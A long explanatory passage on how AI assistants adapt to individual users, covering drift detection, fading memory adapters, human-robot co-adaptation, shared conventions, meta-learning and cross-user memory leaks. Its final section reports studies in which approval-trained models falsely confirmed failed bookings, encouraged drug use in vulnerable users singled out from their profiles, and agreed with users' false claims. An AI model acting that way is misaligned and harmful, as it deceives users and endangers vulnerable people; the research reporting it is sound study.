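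Suppose a text has a per-token probability of 0.20 under the shared model and 0.10 with the adapter. Its novelty is ln(0.20/0.10) = 0.69 and its quality is ln 0.20 = −1.61, so its score is −0.92. The table compares it with three other invented texts.

| New text | p_base | p_adapted | Novelty | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New style, ordinary words | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.69 | −1.61 | −0.92 |
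| The person's usual style | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.69 | −1.61 | −2.30 |
| A new private name | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.69 | −3.91 | −3.22 |
| Random keystrokes | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.92 | −4.61 | −3.69 |

The quality term ranks the keystrokes last even though they are the most novel, but it also ranks the private name below text that the adapter already predicts well. A model trained on everyone's text will often assign a low probability to an expression that only two people use, so this score may suit changes in style better than new conventions.

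The program also scores each text separately, so the score doesn't show whether something odd has happened more than once. It always selects the top 30% as "drift", even in a batch where nothing has changed. Kim and Kim acknowledge that passing noise and sudden changes of topic can produce false drift.

After each update, the program rescores the selected texts and those it stored earlier, and keeps up to 50 that the adapter still predicts badly relative to the shared model. It doesn't train on these again. When the user makes a request, the program looks for up to two relevant stored texts. If it finds any, the model calculates its next-word probabilities with and without them in the input, then averages the two. Suppose the adapted model alone gives "sturdy" a probability of 0.5 and "solid" 0.3, but gives them 0.2 and 0.7 with the person's old reviews in the input. The averages are 0.35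 and 0.50, so it writes "solid".

### How much SPRInG gains

Kim and Kim tested the method on real histories from 100 researchers and 100 Amazon customers, having the model write the researchers' abstracts and the customers' reviews. They divided each history into five consecutive periods. They used the first period to create the initial adapter, introduced the other four one at a time, and used the last tenth of each period as the test.

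A person's abstracts from the first and last periods differed in meaning 7.1 times as much as random parts of the same person's history did. The ratio was 4.1 for reviews and 2.7 for star ratings. But a researcher who moves to a new field may still want abstracts written the same way, and Kim and Kim don't assume that every difference reflects a change of preference.

The scores measure how much the model's texts overlap with what the person wrote. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. CAMA, the strongest competing method on abstracts, trains the model on new examples it already predicts fairly well and replays some old ones.

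| Method | Abstracts: ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L | Reviews: ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 0.301, 0.147 | 0.302, 0.125 |
| CAMA | 0.337, 0.164 | 0.312, 0.125 |
| SPRInG, adapter only | 0.324, 0.155 | 0.313, 0.125 |
| SPRInG, complete | 0.350, 0.190 | 0.326, 0.142 |

The complete SPRInG system did best, but most of its lead came from averaging in the stored texts, and CAMA was tested without that step. On abstracts, SPRInG's adapter alone scored below CAMA.

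The drift score itself made a modest difference. On abstracts, adapters trained on the top 30% reached a ROUGE-1 of 0.324, compared with 0.312 for a random 30% and 0.300 for all the data. On reviews, the corresponding scores were 0.313, 0.312 and 0.309. Selecting by novelty alone or by quality alone worked as well as combining them. If a ranking that ignores the adapter does equally well, the benefit probably doesn't come from detecting drift.

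Word overlap is also a poor measure of whether a model has kept up with someone's preferences. "The hinge is sturdy" and "the hinge is not sturdy" share nearly all their words but have opposite meanings. Kim and Kim also had GPT-4o mini compare pairs of texts. It chose SPRInG's text over CAMA's 56% of the time on abstracts and 68% on reviews, counting ties as half a win, but its choices were only guesses at what the original writers would have liked.

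A test of SPRInG simulated a sudden change by replacing two middle periods of a person's history with someone else's and then switching back. ROUGE-1 stayed within 0.007 of the normal run throughout. This fits the flipped-preference test with simulated users, in which a model quickly reversed what it had learned. It could also mean that SPRInG's output doesn't depend much on whose history it has learned.

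### Facts that should expire

Some information has a predictable lifespan. "I had a bagel for breakfast" is out of date by the next day, while "I work as a teacher" may hold for years. Ordinary weights don't change as time passes, so an adapter keeps both facts until later training happens to overwrite them. In *Some Memories Must Fade*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) therefore built an adapter whose memories are designed to fade.

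The adapter has 32 columns of weights, and software assigns each fact to two of them, which gives 496 possible pairs. Each column has its own lifespan, τ. After t days, the program multiplies the column by

exp(−t/τ)

A small controller network selects whether to store a fact, how many training steps to use and which of five lifespans, from 25 to 20,000 days, to give it. A column loses half its strength in 17 days with the shortest lifespan and in 38 years with the longest. A separate adapter learns to answer "Unknown" when the trace of a fact is weak or missing.

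Real histories rarely show when a fact stopped being true, so the researchers had Gemini 3.7 Flash generate 909 fictional lives, each covering about two to four years. They tested the system on 15 lives it had not trained on, asking about facts before and after they expired. The table gives accuracy averaged over five kinds of fact, then for two particular kinds.

| System | Average accuracy | Lasting facts recalled while valid | Passing facts answered "Unknown" after expiry |
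|---|---|---|---|
| Best standard continual-learning method | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Every fact stored with 80 training steps | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| Text notes managed by a model of the same size | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| Fading adapter with learned controller | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Fading adapter given the true lifespans | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.81 |

Standard methods are designed to prevent forgetting, so they never drop an expired fact. The fading adapter does better on average but recalls only about a third of the lasting facts, mainly because facts share columns and each new fact replaces the lifespan of the columns it uses. The record of the patient's allergy can therefore fade as quickly as the record of this morning's bagel. If the software chose each fact's pair of columns at random, a new fact would have a 12% chance of using at least one of the allergy's columns, and the chance of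 at least one collision would be 93% after 20 new facts. Reserving 32 extra columns for lasting facts raised their recall from 0.34 to 0.75, but doubled the adapter's size and made it much worse at dropping those facts once they expired.

Knowing when a fact expires seems to matter more than storing it in weights. When Vijayvargiya and Lokesh gave the text-based system the true lifespan of each fact, its accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.64, and a much larger model reading the same kind of notes reached 0.82.

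Correcting a stored fact was fairly easy. After the researchers stored a value with 40 training steps, they trained the same columns on a contradictory value, and after 40 or more of these new steps the model always gave the new answer. Finding the right columns is harder. "The doctor changed my tablets" has to update the columns that hold "back meds", although the two phrases share no important words.

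Deletion is harder to guarantee, because a fact counts as deleted in the tests when the model outputs "Unknown", even though a weak trace may remain. Fading only shrinks the numbers in a column. After 30 days with the shortest lifespan, a column keeps 30% of its original strength, so someone with the file could restore it by multiplying it by 3.3, unless later facts had changed it. Setting both columns to zero would remove the trace but damage every other fact that shares them. A fading adapter is useful for keeping an assistant up to date, but a user who asks the developer to erase something needs a stronger guarantee.

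### People who adapt to the machine

Partners also change because of the system they work with. Researchers studied this mutual adaptation long before current language models. The review *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025) includes work from 2002 in which a user and a lifelike agent learned to infer each other's mental states through a game.

The best-known experiments involve robots. In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017), a person and a robot called HERB turn a table to get it through a door. The table moves only if both turn it the same way. The researchers treated the robot's preferred direction as the better one because it gave its sensors a view of the door. They kept only participants who preferred the other direction. People took part online, by clicking buttons and watching videos of the result.

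To decide how long to insist, the robot estimated each person's adaptability, α, the probability that they would switch to the robot's direction at the next step. In a simplified version, the robot starts by treating the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 as equally likely, so it estimates a 50% chance of a switch. After each refusal, it multiplies the probability of each value by 1 − α. Its estimate drops to 25% after one refusal and 17% after two. The robot gives way once the chance is too low to justify more delay.

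With the robot that adapted, 57% of people ended up turning the table the robot's way, compared with 26% of people with a robot that had learned their preference by swapping roles with them. A third robot never gave way, so everyone had to comply, and people trusted it less than the one that adapted.

Nikolaidis and Hsu found much the same with a real robot arm, which 51 people steered towards one of two bottles with a joystick (*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, 2017). When the arm adapted to people but also guided them towards the better bottle, nine of 16 had switched to that bottle by the last trial. When it only followed them, two of 17 switched. Trust did not differ significantly between the two groups.

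People also learn how adaptable the machine is, so a machine that always gives way can lead its partner to stop adapting. In a later experiment by Nikolaidis and colleagues, 58 people turned the table with the robot and then met it in a hallway, where either the person or the robot had to step aside. Of those who had refused to adapt to the robot with the table, 79% refused again. They had all seen it give in, and one explained, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground." Of those who had adapted with the table, only half did so in the hallway.

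### When two learners settle

In the lever game, two players who always copied each other after a mismatch kept swapping levers and never matched. In a pilot study with 30 people, Nikolaidis and colleagues saw the person and the robot switch directions back and forth in a similar way in 23% of the runs. The robot based its estimate on only the previous step, so when a person went back to their own direction, it concluded that they were following its last move. Using three steps gave a much better estimate, but the researchers warn that a very long memory makes the robot slow to detect real changes.

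The basic problem does not depend on robots. Suppose two partners use different names for something, and after each failure they switch to the other's name with probabilities s and r. They agree next time only if exactly one of them switches, which has the probability

s(1 − r) + r(1 − s)

| How often each switches after a failure | Chance of agreeing next time | Average number of further attempts |
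|---|---|---|
| Both always | 0% | They never agree |
| Both 90% | 18% | 5.6 |
| Both 50% | 50% | 2 |
| One 90%, the other 10% | 82% | 1.2 |
| Both 10% | 18% | 5.6 |

Two partners who both adapt very readily do as badly as two who hardly adapt at all. They agree fastest when one leads and the other follows, and it doesn't matter which one leads. In *NestRL* (2026), agents trained for mutual adaptation in Overcooked developed roughly this division of labour, with one trying things out while the other waited and followed.

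The table also assumes that partners keep a name once it works. *Becoming Team Members* (van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx, 2021) describes learning together as alternating stages of adapting to each other and sustaining what worked. Language models don't always sustain what worked. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, people reused more of a description if it had worked the last time. GPT-5 did too when it described figures to another copy of itself, but when it described them to people, success made no detectable difference to how much it reused.

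The researchers then told GPT-5 to use analogies and to keep shortening its descriptions. It reused successful wording more often, and its messages were about as short as people's. Accuracy improved slightly but remained well below that of human pairs. Reusing successful wording is therefore not enough if the partners see the figures differently, since each may find the other's labels hard to understand.

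### Slower updates

Many habits change by degrees. Suppose a model writes 45-word answers and its user wants five-word ones. After each exchange, the model moves a fraction a of the way towards the user's current expectation, and the user's expectation moves a fraction b of the way towards the model's current length. Each exchange multiplies the gap by

1 − a − b

When a person and a model adapt to each other at the same time, each closes some fraction of the gap between them at every step. If these fractions, a and b, add up to less than 1, the gap shrinks steadily. If the sum is between 1 and 2, the partners overshoot and swap sides but still converge. If it is exactly 2, they trade places indefinitely. A model that adapts more slowly therefore makes overshooting less likely.

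But slowing the model down also changes where they end up. They settle at

(45b + 5a) / (a + b)

words. If the model moves 30% of the way each time and the user 10%, they settle at 15 words. If the model moves 10% and the user 30%, they settle at 35. Both pairs close the gap at the same rate, but in the slower model's case the user has done most of the adapting. A stable relationship is therefore no proof that the model has learned what the person wanted.

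Updating less often has similar effects. A model that updates once a week is predictable between updates, so its user can learn how to work with it. Each update can also draw on many exchanges, so one odd request has little influence. But a user whose needs change waits half a week on average for the next update, and phrases the user relies on may stop working after it. A developer could reduce the delay by adding a correction to the model's input immediately and training it into the weights only if it is still valid weeks later.

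Waiting doesn't solve the problem that the record shows how the person behaved with the old model. A patient may say "the small blue bottle labeled Flexeril" every day because the assistant kept misunderstanding "back meds". If an update treated this as the patient's preferred wording, the new model would learn a habit that the old one had caused.

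## What should carry over to a new partner or a new task?

Only some of what an assistant learns from one person will be useful with the next. A nurse who changes patients still knows how to read a prescription, but "back meds" may now mean a different bottle. If the first patient develops a new illness, the nurse has to learn new treatments but already knows how the patient talks. An AI system that stores everything in one set of weights has no simple way to keep its medical knowledge while replacing one patient's terms with another's, or to keep the terms while updating the medical knowledge.

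### Separating the rules from the partner

*On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Shih, Sawhney and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes behaviour that a task's rules require from behaviour that depends on a partner's conventions. Every basketball player has to dribble, whoever the teammates are. A raised hand that means "pass to me" is a convention, because another signal would work as well. A player who joins a new team can already dribble and only has to learn the signals.

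The main example resembles the lever game. Two players each choose one of four arms and score only if both choose the same good arm. The game has several contexts, each with its own good arms. If a context has only one good arm, the rules determine the choice. If arms 2 and 4 are both good, the rules exclude the other two, but the pair still needs a convention to choose between 2 and 4.

The agent's network has a task module, which it uses with everyone, and a separate partner module for each partner. The task module takes the situation s and gives each action a a probability, g(a | s). It also passes a summary of the situation, z, to the partner module, which produces its own probabilities, hᵢ(a | z). The agent multiplies the two:

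πᵢ(a | s) = g(a | s) × hᵢ(a | z) / Zᵢ

where Zᵢ is the sum of the products over all actions, so that the results add up to 1. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 | Arm 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task module | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Partner module | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Product | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Agent's policy | 0 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.06 |

The partner module gives some probability to arms 1 and 3, which never pay, and the task module cancels it.

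Multiplication alone doesn't put each piece of knowledge in the right module. A task module that gave every arm 0.25, combined with a partner module of (0, 0.94, 0, 0.06), would produce the same policy. But the agent would then have to learn which arms are bad all over again with each new partner. Shih and colleagues therefore add a penalty during training:

D(s) = Σₐ | g(a | s) − (1/n) Σᵢ πᵢ(a | s) |

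The penalty is zero when the task module matches the agent's average policy across its n training partners. Suppose a second partner prefers arm 4 as strongly as the first prefers arm 2. The average policy is then (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5), so the penalty is 0 for the task module in the table and 1 for the module that gives every arm a probability of 0.25.

For a new partner, the researchers keep the task module, start a fresh partner module and train both. If the fresh module treats all arms alike, the agent starts out equally likely to choose either of the two good arms and doesn't waste turns on the others. For a new task with familiar partners, they freeze the partner modules and retrain the task module.

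### Do conventions survive a change of task?

Freezing the partner modules makes sense only if partners keep their conventions when the task changes. Shih and colleagues tested this with 23 pairs of people, who sat in separate rooms and saw each other's choices only after each try. Each pair had five tries at a game with three contexts, then immediately played a second game. In context C, arms 2 and 4 were good in both games. In context B, the good arms changed from 3 and 4 to 1 and 2.

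In context C, 13 of the 23 pairs matched on a good arm on their first try in the first game, and 22 did in the second. In context B, only 11 pairs did so in the second game. General practice would have helped in both contexts, so the pairs must have carried over something specific to context C.

By the end of the first game, 18 pairs had settled on arm 2 in context C and four on arm 4. When the second game began, 21 of these 22 pairs immediately returned to the arm they had settled on, including all four that used arm 4. But pairs mostly didn't extend their conventions to the new arms in context B. Of the 16 pairs that had settled on the lower-numbered good arm there, only three matched on the lower-numbered good arm after the change. The second game followed within minutes, so the study doesn't show how long such conventions last.

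The researchers then tested the network on a larger arm game, a block-placing task and a small version of Hanabi with one colour and a maximum score of 5. In the block task, the agent sees a two-by-two goal grid with a red and a blue block and has to help recreate it. The agent moves only the red block, and its partner moves only the blue one without seeing the goal. The agent therefore has to place the red block correctly and also use its moves to signal where the blue one goes. Placing the red block correctly depends on the rules, while signalling depends on how this partner reads signals.

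The network with the penalty generally adapted to new partners better than the alternatives, which included a single network for all partners and a modular network without the penalty. In the arm and block games, it also did better than the modular network without the penalty when familiar partners faced a changed task, with no practice on the new combination. The researchers didn't test this in Hanabi because it is hard to change the task there without changing the conventions. All the partners were programs, and there were few of them. In one version of the block task, the agent trained with only three.

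### Where the separation breaks down

The method assumes that the agent correctly identifies its partner. A patient, a daughter and a nurse may share a tablet, and an assistant that mistakes one for another will apply the wrong partner module.

It also assumes that partners are roughly rational, so that an action nearly everyone takes is probably one the task requires. But people can also share a convention. An agent trained only with British drivers would learn to treat driving on the left as a requirement of the task. The human data contain a milder example. In context C, 18 of 22 pairs chose arm 2, so the average best response would be about 0.82 for arm 2 and 0.18 for arm 4, although the rules favor neither. That average is a good first guess about a stranger, but it reflects a popular habit as well as the rules.

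Another assumption is that a partner's choice in one context reveals nothing about their choices in others. If half of all partners always pick the lower of two good arms and half always pick the higher, the average is even in every context. The task module therefore gives the two arms equal odds in each new context, although one observation would be enough to predict the partner's choice in all of them.

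The partners in these experiments also kept their conventions while the agent learned. *ConventionPlay* (2026) studies partners who adapt too. In games where some conventions paid more than others, its method scored 10 to 50% higher than rival methods with adaptive partners, and up to 5% lower with partners who never changed. In one game, the rival methods often deadlocked because each agent waited for the other to commit.

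Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when the partner and the task are both new, using a foraging game in which two agents score by meeting at one of two places and staying there. Agents trained by self-play on many arrangements coped well with new ones. When the partner was new as well, they scored only about half as much as an agent trained with varied arrangements and partners. That agent had no separate modules, so variety in training can provide some of the same benefit.

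### How far a name extends

Names are a good test of whether situations are really unrelated, because a name's meaning can extend to similar things. *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, the study of 151 pairs mentioned earlier, tested how far names extend. Each person first described 20 tangrams alone. The partners then played a reference game with ten other tangrams, and finally described the original 20 for each other without feedback. The tangrams came in families of three lookalikes, with one from each family in the game and the other two among the original 20.

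After the game, partners described the undiscussed lookalikes more similarly than before, but only by 0.03 on a measure of similarity in meaning where identical descriptions score 1. People's descriptions of a new figure were also closer to the ones they had used in the game when the two figures looked more alike. This resemblance rose faster than linearly with visual similarity, so people mostly extended their descriptions to close lookalikes.

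The conventions may not explain the whole increase. People wrote the first descriptions for nobody in particular and the last ones for their partner, which could have made the last ones more alike even without conventions. If conventions were responsible, the increase should have been larger for families whose game figure came up five times than for families whose figure came up once. The estimated difference was tiny and its 95% interval included zero, although a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured a difference. Comparing how alike descriptions are between partners and between people from different pairs would help settle the question.

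Even a small effect contradicts the idea that conventions are tied to single objects. If a patient calls the medicine for back pain "back meds", then "stomach meds" probably means the antacid. If the name instead refers to the medicine at the back of the shelf, it extends more naturally to "front meds". A system can make these guesses, and ask the patient to confirm them, only if it has learned the reason for the name as well as which bottle it refers to.

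### From one partner to everyone

Experience with one partner should also change what an agent expects from the next, but by how much? *From partners to populations* answers this with a hierarchical model, meaning one with a level for each partner and a level for people in general. In the equation at the start, Θ stood for fixed assumptions about how people talk. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues treat Θ as uncertain too, and infer it together with every partner's own usage:

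P(θ¹, …, θⁿ, Θ | D) ∝ P(Θ) × Πᵢ [ P(Dⁱ | θⁱ) P(θⁱ | Θ) ]

Πᵢ means that the terms for all n partners are multiplied together. Each partner's record Dⁱ gives direct evidence about that partner's θⁱ, and gives evidence about Θ only through θⁱ.

For example, suppose the prior for "back meds" again favours the back-pain reading by four to one and carries as much weight as ten earlier patients, two of whom meant the back of the shelf. Each request that fits the shelf is again eight times as probable under the shelf reading.

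| Evidence from one patient | Chance that this patient means the shelf | Chance that the next patient does |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| One request | 67% | 24% |
| Two requests | 94% | 27% |
| A hundred requests | almost 100% | 27% |

The first request changes the expectation about this patient by 47 percentage points and the expectation about the next patient by four. Nothing more this patient says can raise the expectation about the next patient above 27%, because it is all evidence about one person. Five different patients who clearly mean the shelf would raise it to 47%, but it would stay at 20% if only one of the five did.

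Statisticians call this partial pooling. With complete pooling, the system would treat every request as if it came from a separate patient, so after a hundred requests from one person, it would assign a 93% probability that the next patient means the shelf. With no pooling, it would start at 20% for every new patient, however many earlier patients had meant the shelf.

Hawkins, Franke and colleagues compared these three possibilities with the behaviour of 92 people in groups of four. Each person played a tangram game with the other three members in turn, for 16 trials per partner, and could see when the partner changed. Complete pooling predicts that descriptions stay short when a new partner arrives, while no pooling predicts that they return to their original length. People's descriptions fell between these predictions, getting longer at each change of partner but starting shorter with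 each new partner than with the one before.

Practice could also explain the shorter first descriptions, since people may get better at describing tangrams. The study's best evidence against this is that members of the same group increasingly used the same words even when they weren't playing with each other, while different groups settled on different words. Practice alone wouldn't give each group its own vocabulary. However, the groups were very small, and each person had only three partners.

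Two levels, one for a single partner and one for everyone, are also too few for most real communities. For example, a phrase may be common among nurses but unknown to their patients. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues note that their model could include levels in between. An assistant could then apply what it learned from one nurse mainly to other nurses.

### Learning a better starting point

A large network can't calculate these probabilities, but training can imitate the pattern. Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues suggested meta-learning, which trains a model so that it can learn new tasks quickly. Each partner counts as a task. In the best-known method, MAML, an inner loop starts from the shared model and takes a step on a few of partner i's examples:

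θⁱ = Θ − α ∇Lⁱ(Θ)

Here ∇Lⁱ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and α is the size of the step. An outer loop tests the adapted models on other examples from the same partners and changes the shared model to reduce their total loss:

Θ ← Θ − β ∇ Σᵢ Lⁱ(θⁱ)

In a model with a single weight θ that starts at 0, a partner whose ideal value is 1 has the loss (θ − 1)². If α is 0.25, the inner step moves that partner's copy of the weight to 0.5. If β is 0.1 and two partners both want 1, the outer step moves the shared weight to 0.1. If one partner wants 1 and the other wants −1, their effects cancel and the shared weight stays at 0, while their own copies still move to 0.5 and −0.5. The shared model therefore changes slowly, and only in directions that partners agree on.

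The outer loop optimizes the shared model's performance after adaptation, so the best starting point may not suit anyone before adaptation. Unlike the Bayesian version, basic MAML keeps only one value of Θ and doesn't explicitly represent how much people vary.

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. The model combines two shared scoring functions, using different weights for each person. In one dataset, 1,287 people had about six conversations each. The researchers trained the model on half of the people, then adapted it to each of the others using half of that person's data.

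| Model | Accuracy on the remaining data from new people |
|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 64.2% |
| Personal weights without meta-learning | 63.1% |
| Personal weights with meta-learning | 64.9% |

Personalisation without a good starting point was worse than no personalisation. With a good starting point, it helped, but by less than a percentage point. For the worst-served tenth of new people, the model's accuracy was 37.9%, worse than a coin toss. Part of this is bad luck, because each person had few test questions and the model would score low for some of them by chance. But average accuracy can improve even when the shared starting point doesn't suit some people.

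Meta-learning can also appear to work when it has learned nothing about adapting to people. In *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users*, Byrne, Dylan and colleagues (2026) applied it to an instruction instead of a model's weights. The instruction told a frozen model how to turn someone's history into a short profile. Software repeatedly rewrote the instruction and kept the versions that gave better predictions. The final instruction did no better than the original handwritten one on 200 new users in each of two tasks.

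It also did no better than an instruction developed with mismatched histories, where each person's profile came from somebody else's data. Mixing up the histories hardly changed the scores that guided the search, so the search could not favour instructions that made good use of a person's own history. For predicting ratings, simply putting a person's relevant past ratings in the input worked better. The mismatch test is a useful control for any such claim, much like Wang and colleagues' spliced pairs.

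The outer loop can even absorb one pair's conventions. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) studied trained learning rules in Overcooked. Tuning a rule alongside a partner who was also adapting tended to make the resulting agents worse with other partners, though the effect was clear in only one of two conditions. Tuning it with reference partners who did not respond to the agent avoided the problem. A shared model that learns from long relationships may likewise pick up habits that only make sense within them.

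### Merging lessons from many users

Putting lessons from many users into a shared model helps new users starting with their first message, and it lets people with too little data of their own benefit from each other's corrections. In the *OpenClaw-RL* experiments, the three simulated users got satisfactory answers sooner when they shared one model. However, those users wanted similar things, and sharing a model helps less when people disagree.

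The developer therefore has to decide how widely each lesson applies. Li, Pan and colleagues make this decision part of the learning problem, which is to find both the lesson in a reply and the conditions under which it holds. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, points to reward models that split each score into a shared part and a part for the individual user. Accuracy would belong in the shared part and a taste for kitchen analogies in the personal part. A developer could store the personal part in that user's adapter.

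Some lessons apply beyond the exchange they came from. For example, a system might learn that when one patient says "back meds", they mean the Flexeril. That is useless with other patients, and could be dangerous if they take a different medicine for back pain. But the more general lesson that patients often name a medicine after the complaint it treats would help with all of them.

The simplest way to merge is to train on everyone's messages together, which is close to complete pooling. Someone who sends a hundred messages a day then has a hundred times as much influence as someone who sends one. Counting each person once, as the hierarchical model in effect does, would prevent a few heavy users from setting the defaults. But it would not protect people with unusual needs, whose habits would still look like noise in the average.

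Storing lessons as text labeled with their owner's name doesn't reliably stop them from spreading either. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) tested agents that could read memories from several users. Each preference carried a label with its source, and the prompt told the agents not to apply other people's preferences, but some did anyway. One user's record specified extra ice in a milk tea, but the agent followed another user's earlier order for the same drink, served hot. In programming tasks, agents adopted another user's naming rule and broke the rule of the person they were working for.

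The same process that led to a hot drink instead of a cold one can also expose private facts. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with synthetic users by Mudgal and colleagues, who traced leaks between users to searches of a shared memory store that returned someone else's entries. Either dividing the store by user or checking who owned each entry before the model could use it prevented these leaks. These controls work because software enforces them, whereas the agents in the milk tea example had to follow an instruction.

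Neither control is available once a fact is in the shared weights, because weights don't record whose data changed them. The developer has to filter the lessons before training. One option is to admit a lesson only if it has come up independently with, say, 50 people. That would keep out one patient's address and one patient's name for a bottle, but also a correction to a dangerous dose that only one careful nurse had noticed, so a person would still have to review some of the rare lessons.

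## What can adaptation to one person do to that person and to others?

An assistant can learn what its partner wants and still do harm. Suppose the patient says that a double dose of the "back meds" is safe because a friend takes one. The patient decides what "back meds" means and whether the pills come with warm water, but the patient's opinion doesn't affect whether the dose is safe. An assistant that also defers to its partner about safety will sometimes agree with something false.

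Researchers use the term sycophancy for excessive agreement and flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as agreement where the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Accepting a person's taste or a true statement doesn't count as sycophancy.

### Agreement at the expense of truth

People can sincerely approve of a wrong answer, as the customers in Kongsilp's experiment did. Suppose the patient gives a thumbs-up to 80% of answers that agree about the double dose and to 50% of answers that correct it. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups will agree more often, and the ratings won't show that the dose was wrong. Patients who already know the safe dose would give the correction a thumbs-up, but they aren't the ones who need it.

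In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip but the booking tool returned an error, and users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about it. The model learned to confirm bookings that didn't exist. In another, users described an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave good ratings to responses that encouraged them. The original model had given almost entirely sensible advice, but harmful answers appeared within a few rounds of training.

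The researchers then changed the drug-use setting and others like it so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged them, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. Treating the two groups differently earns the highest average rating, so training on approval favours this kind of personalisation.

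The safeguards had mixed results. Adding safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harmful encouragement but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

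The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues call one of their other settings unrealistic, so the study shows what training on approval can produce but not how often it would. They expected separate adapters for each user to make the problem worse. One likely reason is that a vulnerable user's adapter would be trained without ratings from the other 98% of users, and wouldn't need to distinguish vulnerable users from the rest.

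*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later tested real weight updates with real people. The 530 participants, from 52 countries, had rated model responses two years earlier and now talked to four versions of Llama without knowing which was which. One version was trained on everyone's ratings together, and another also learned a small set of vectors for each person. The third had a description of the person in its input, and the fourth was an ordinary Llama.

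On a 100-point scale, people rated the personally tuned version 5.8 points higher than ordinary Llama and the version tuned on pooled ratings 4.3 points higher. They rated the version with a description 3.6 points lower than ordinary Llama, largely because its answers were shorter. Fine-tuning also raised sycophancy by 0.50 points and relationship-seeking (acting like a friend instead of a tool) by 0.63, on 1-to-10 scales scored by another model. These increases are for the two fine-tuned versions together, so they don't show that tailoring to the individual added any sycophancy.

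With answer length and other traits held constant, people's ratings were 2.25 points higher for each extra point of sycophancy. Half a point more sycophancy would therefore account for about 1.1 points of the fine-tuned models' advantage, and their more specific answers would account for about 2.2 points. These are only correlations, but they suggest that flattery contributed less to the models' appeal than concrete advice did.

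How much people reward unwarranted agreement also seems to depend on their role. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of human choices between model answers, including Chatbot Arena, where users judge answers on an open platform, and Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. When the user had made a false claim about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters preferred the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. Community Alignment annotators preferred the less agreeable answer 2.3 points more often. Someone rating their own assistant is more like a Chatbot Arena voter.

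### Memory can have the same effect

A model can also become more sycophantic without any training, just because its input describes the user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 US college students use a chatbot for two weeks, with an average of 90 queries each. They then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

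| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the person's conversations | Change with a profile based on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

In three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it summarised. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction may matter more than the information in the profile.

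Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a more controlled test on 14 models, using 3,298 messages in which invented users invited unwarranted agreement. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. Someone else's profile made little difference, so the increase wasn't just a response to extra text. Agreement rose in every model, from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. The effect shrank to 2.4 points when a long, unrelated conversation about science and maths separated the profile from the message.

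Part of the problem is how software turns conversations into notes. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception and an assistant responds. They then asked a model a related question, giving it either the whole conversation or the notes that a commercial memory system had extracted. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched from a right answer to the user's wrong one in 5.7% of cases with the whole conversation and 41.2% with notes from Mem0. On science questions, the rates were 1.1% and 3.5%.

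The notes tended to keep the user's claim and drop the correction. With Mem0, results were similar whether the assistant had supported the user's moral misconception (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). The rate fell to 6.9% when the user accepted the criticism, because the user's own words then contained the correction. The researchers reduced sycophancy by also storing the assistant's side of the conversation or by summarising the whole exchange.

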